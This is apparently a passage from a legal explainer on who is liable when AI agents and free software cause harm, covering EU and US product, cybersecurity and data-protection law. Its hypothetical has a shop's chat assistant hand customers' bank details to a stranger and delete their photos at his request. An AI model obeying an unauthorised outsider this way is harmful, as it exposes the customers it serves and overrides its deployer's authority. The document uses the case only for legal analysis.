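None of these high-risk rules applies yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for sensitive areas such as recruitment will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Articles 25 and 26 are in the same part of the Act, so they are delayed too. A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant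 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The delay did not affect the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists it among the obligations in force since 2 August 2026.

### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Courts can presume some of this if the manufacturer withholds evidence or the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The 1985 directive it replaces left doubt about what counted as a product. The new one expressly includes software, whether it runs on the customer's machine or as an online service.

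The new rules apply to products marketed after 8 December 2026. The original text set the date at 9 December, which would have left a product launched that day under neither set of rules, because the 1985 rules cover only products marketed before 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. Member states have until 9 December to pass their national laws, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The releases of Ray and OpenClaw that attackers exploited all came out before these dates, so the new rules don't cover them. An update that substantially modifies a product can bring it under the new rules.

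A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what a particular buyer expected. Courts consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, the reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any cybersecurity requirements.

A warning is therefore relevant but not decisive. In the recitals, the numbered reasons that come before a law's articles and help courts interpret it, the European Parliament and Council say that warnings cannot make "an otherwise defective product safe", so manufacturers can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

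Because of the word "otherwise", the maker of a single-user agent could argue that its agent isn't defective at all, and that the page limiting it to one user describes the product, much as a label might describe a lamp as unsuitable for outdoor use. Whether that argument succeeds would depend largely on how foreseeable the other use was. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator losing concentration. An owner who set a password on OpenClaw and put an ordinary proxy in front of it fits that description well, and better than someone who deliberately switches off a clearly labelled protection.

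The recitals also describe foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". This helps the makers of security testing tools. Breaking into a network with Cobalt Strike is not lawful behaviour, so the victim would struggle to show that the tool was defective merely because it enabled the break-in.

If a criminal exploits a defect that makes an agent less safe than the public is entitled to expect, the maker still owes the victim full compensation. The same applies if a careless deployer contributed to the damage, because Article 13 does not let the acts of third parties reduce the maker's liability. Only fault by the injured person, or by someone she is responsible for, can reduce it. A maker who has paid might be able to recover some of the money from the deployer under national law.

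A later version with better defaults does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so a claimant could not win a case about Ray 2.51 just by pointing to the login in version 2.61. Without this rule, makers would have a reason to delay such improvements.

Only people, not companies, can claim under the Directive. They can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; for damage to property, unless they use it only for work; and for the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. The Directive leaves data leaks, privacy infringements and purely financial losses to other laws, so stolen passwords and hijacked processors, the usual harm in the Ray attacks, would not qualify.

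### Free software and the companies that build on it

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting code in a public repository is not commercial in itself, and supply by a non-profit organisation usually isn't either. Charging for the software is commercial. So is asking for personal data in return, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

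When a company builds free software written by volunteers into a product and sells it, the company is liable for defects in that software and the volunteers are not. But if a firm installs the free software itself and sells nothing built on it, an injured person may have no manufacturer to sue under the Directive.

She could argue that the firm became the manufacturer by substantially modifying the software and putting it into service. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. But it is doubtful that connecting unaltered software to a customer chat counts as modifying it. For high-risk uses, the AI Act avoids this problem because a change of purpose is enough.

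A commercial component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect comes from the design of the larger product. This defence fits MCP's local launch command quite well. If a company lets visitors to its website fill in the command, the supplier of a commercial development kit could argue that the defect came from the company's design. The injured person would have to show that the kit was defective too.

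### Secure defaults under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer must deliver its products in a "secure by default configuration" that users can restore, unless the manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Annex I of the Act also requires protection against unauthorised access, such as a login, and a design that gives attackers few ways in.

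How these requirements apply depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, which must cover reasonably foreseeable use as well as the intended purpose and operating environment. Since the attacks of 2024, the maker of a tool like Ray could hardly argue that an exposed cluster is unforeseeable, though it could argue that the tool's intended operating environment is a sealed network, where a login adds little.

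Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72. The duty also covers products sold before the rest of the Act applies.

Like the Directive, the Act covers free software only if somebody supplies it commercially, according to the European Commission. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the Commission's guidance treats a project as commercial if it sells the software, offers a paid enterprise edition or uses the software to make money from services. Accepting donations without intending to make a profit is not commercial. Mitchell (2024), in *Free and Open in the Latest Draft of the EU Cyber Resilience Act*, found this rule in a late draft, and it remained in the final text. The free version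 of Ray is harder to classify because Anyscale sells a hosted version while a foundation houses the project.

The Act sets lighter duties for foundations of this kind, which it calls open-source software stewards. According to Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards*, a steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial activities. Stewards must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain vulnerabilities and incidents. They do not have to guarantee a secure default, and the authorities can't fine them. These duties appear to start in December 2027, because their article was not among those that took effect early. A volunteer working alone isn't a legal person, so she has none of these duties.

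A manufacturer that uses a volunteer's code must check it for security problems. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* adds that if the manufacturer finds a vulnerability, it should inform whoever maintains the code and share details of any fix. Manufacturers that break the Act's main requirements face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

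### Design defects and warnings in the United States

American courts often draw on the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and lawyers. It is not a statute, and some states follow it more closely than others.

Under section 2 of the Restatement, a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without that design. It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced those risks and the product is not reasonably safe without them. A maker that can reasonably remove a risk by design must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. According to the Restatement, a warning may not reach users, who may also be inattentive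 or not motivated enough to follow it. The previous Restatement had let sellers assume that people would read and heed warnings.

OpenClaw's early gateway, which required no login if the owner had set no password, illustrates the test for a design defect. Requiring a token was an obvious alternative, and the developers' quick switch to it shows that it was feasible. In federal court, a claimant could not use that switch to prove that the earlier design was defective, but could use it to show that the alternative was feasible if the developers disputed that.

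Such a claim would face other obstacles. The Restatement's rules apply to businesses that sell or distribute products, not to hobbyists, and generally don't cover purely financial loss. Courts also haven't settled when software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed, but that was one trial court's preliminary ruling. If a criminal misused the tool, a court would also ask whether the maker could have foreseen the crime, and might decide that the crime broke the causal link between the maker's conduct and the harm.

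Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to both makers and deployers, with no exception for free software. It does not by itself make anyone liable, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else shares the fault.

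Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified a system or intentionally used it contrary to its intended purpose. The bill's definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, which traditional product liability often leaves out. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

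### A free assistant in front of customers

Suppose a furniture shop in France installs a free personal assistant that volunteers publish for use by one person. The shop connects the assistant to its customer records and puts it in a chat window on its website. A stranger asks for the latest orders, and the assistant sends him the names, addresses and bank details of 2,000 customers.

The most important law here is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The shop is the "controller" because it decides why and how to use the data. It must keep the data reasonably secure, notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about a leak like this, and tell the customers if the risk to them is high. Customers can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss.

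In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, that fear of misuse can count as damage and that the controller has to prove its security was appropriate. A controller also does not escape liability merely because an outsider carried out the attack. The furniture shop would find it very hard to prove that its security was appropriate if the assistant's documentation warned against letting strangers write to the agent.

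| Law | The shop | The volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Responsible as controller | No duties, because they never handle the data |
| AI Act | Should make sure that customers know they are talking to an AI | Largely exempt, because the software is free and not high-risk |
| Product Liability Directive | Not liable, because a leak is not covered damage | Not liable, for the same reason and because they are not commercial |
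| Cyber Resilience Act | No duties, because it supplies no software product | No duties if they are not commercial |

If the shop instead buys a ready-made customer service agent from a company that built it on the volunteers' code, the shop is still the controller, but it may have a claim against the seller under their contract. If the Cyber Resilience Act covers the product, the seller will also have to deliver it with secure defaults from December 2027.

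Responsibility also depends on the kind of harm. Suppose the stranger gets the assistant to delete family photos that customers had uploaded for printing on cushions. If no copies exist, the loss counts as damage under the Product Liability Directive, and the seller of a defective ready-made agent would have to compensate the customers even if it had taken all reasonable care. If the shop had installed the free assistant itself, the customers might have no manufacturer to sue and would have to rely on the GDPR, their contracts with the shop or national negligence law.

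If the shop also used the assistant to rank job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system once Article 25 applies.

If the shop were in California, its customers could sue it for negligence. Under AB 316, the shop couldn't defend itself by arguing that the assistant had sent the records on its own. A state privacy law also lets customers of larger businesses claim roughly $100 to $800 each when poor security exposes certain kinds of data. For 2,000 customers, that is $200,000 to $1.6 million. The volunteers' licence probably disclaims all liability, but only the shop accepted it, so it would not bind the customers. If the customers sued the volunteers, their main difficulty would be showing that people who gave away software owed strangers a duty of care.

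### Whether volunteers should owe more

In *Questioning the Conventional Wisdom on Liability and Open Source Software* (Lawfare, 2024), John Speed Meyers and Paul Gibert challenged the common view that open-source developers should bear no liability. The best argument for wider duties is that a program is just as dangerous whether or not its makers earn money from it. Volunteers can also be better placed than deployers to fix a flaw, as OpenClaw's developers were with its login. An exemption based on commercial activity also leaves out a lot of software that people rely on, as the FSFE (2023), the European free software association, pointed out about the draft Cyber Resilience Act.

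The FSFE doubted that liability alone would improve security and warned that the proposals would harm smaller and non-profit projects. The Eclipse Foundation and other open-source organisations warned in an open letter that the draft Cyber Resilience Act would have a "chilling effect" on open-source development. ITPro's *Open source advocates "cautiously optimistic" about Cyber Resilience Act* credits the public outcry with getting the EU to relax some of the strictest rules. OpenForum Europe (2023) welcomed the final wording, because under a broad reading of "commercial", publishing any code could have raised legal questions and the risk of fines. In the United States, the Biden administration's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy also argued for holding companies that sell software responsible, rather than the developers of the free components inside it.

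Volunteers have no sales from which to pay damages or buy insurance, and they can stop publishing at any time. Holding them strictly liable could therefore leave deployers with abandoned software that nobody repairs. The furniture shop earns money from the assistant, decides who may write to it, and can choose a different product. Making the shop pay for a leak gives customers someone to sue and the shop a reason to read the documentation.

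This argument is weaker if the deployer has no money or nobody can find it, or if the victims had no dealings with it, as when a captured server attacks strangers. Even then, a volunteer is unlikely to have the money to compensate thousands of people. A more realistic reform would extend something like the steward's duties to very widely used projects with no foundation behind them. Their maintainers would need a working address for security reports and a written policy for handling them, and public money could help the smaller teams comply. But even these duties would mean a lot of unpaid work for a project that receives 16 reports a day, as OpenClaw did.
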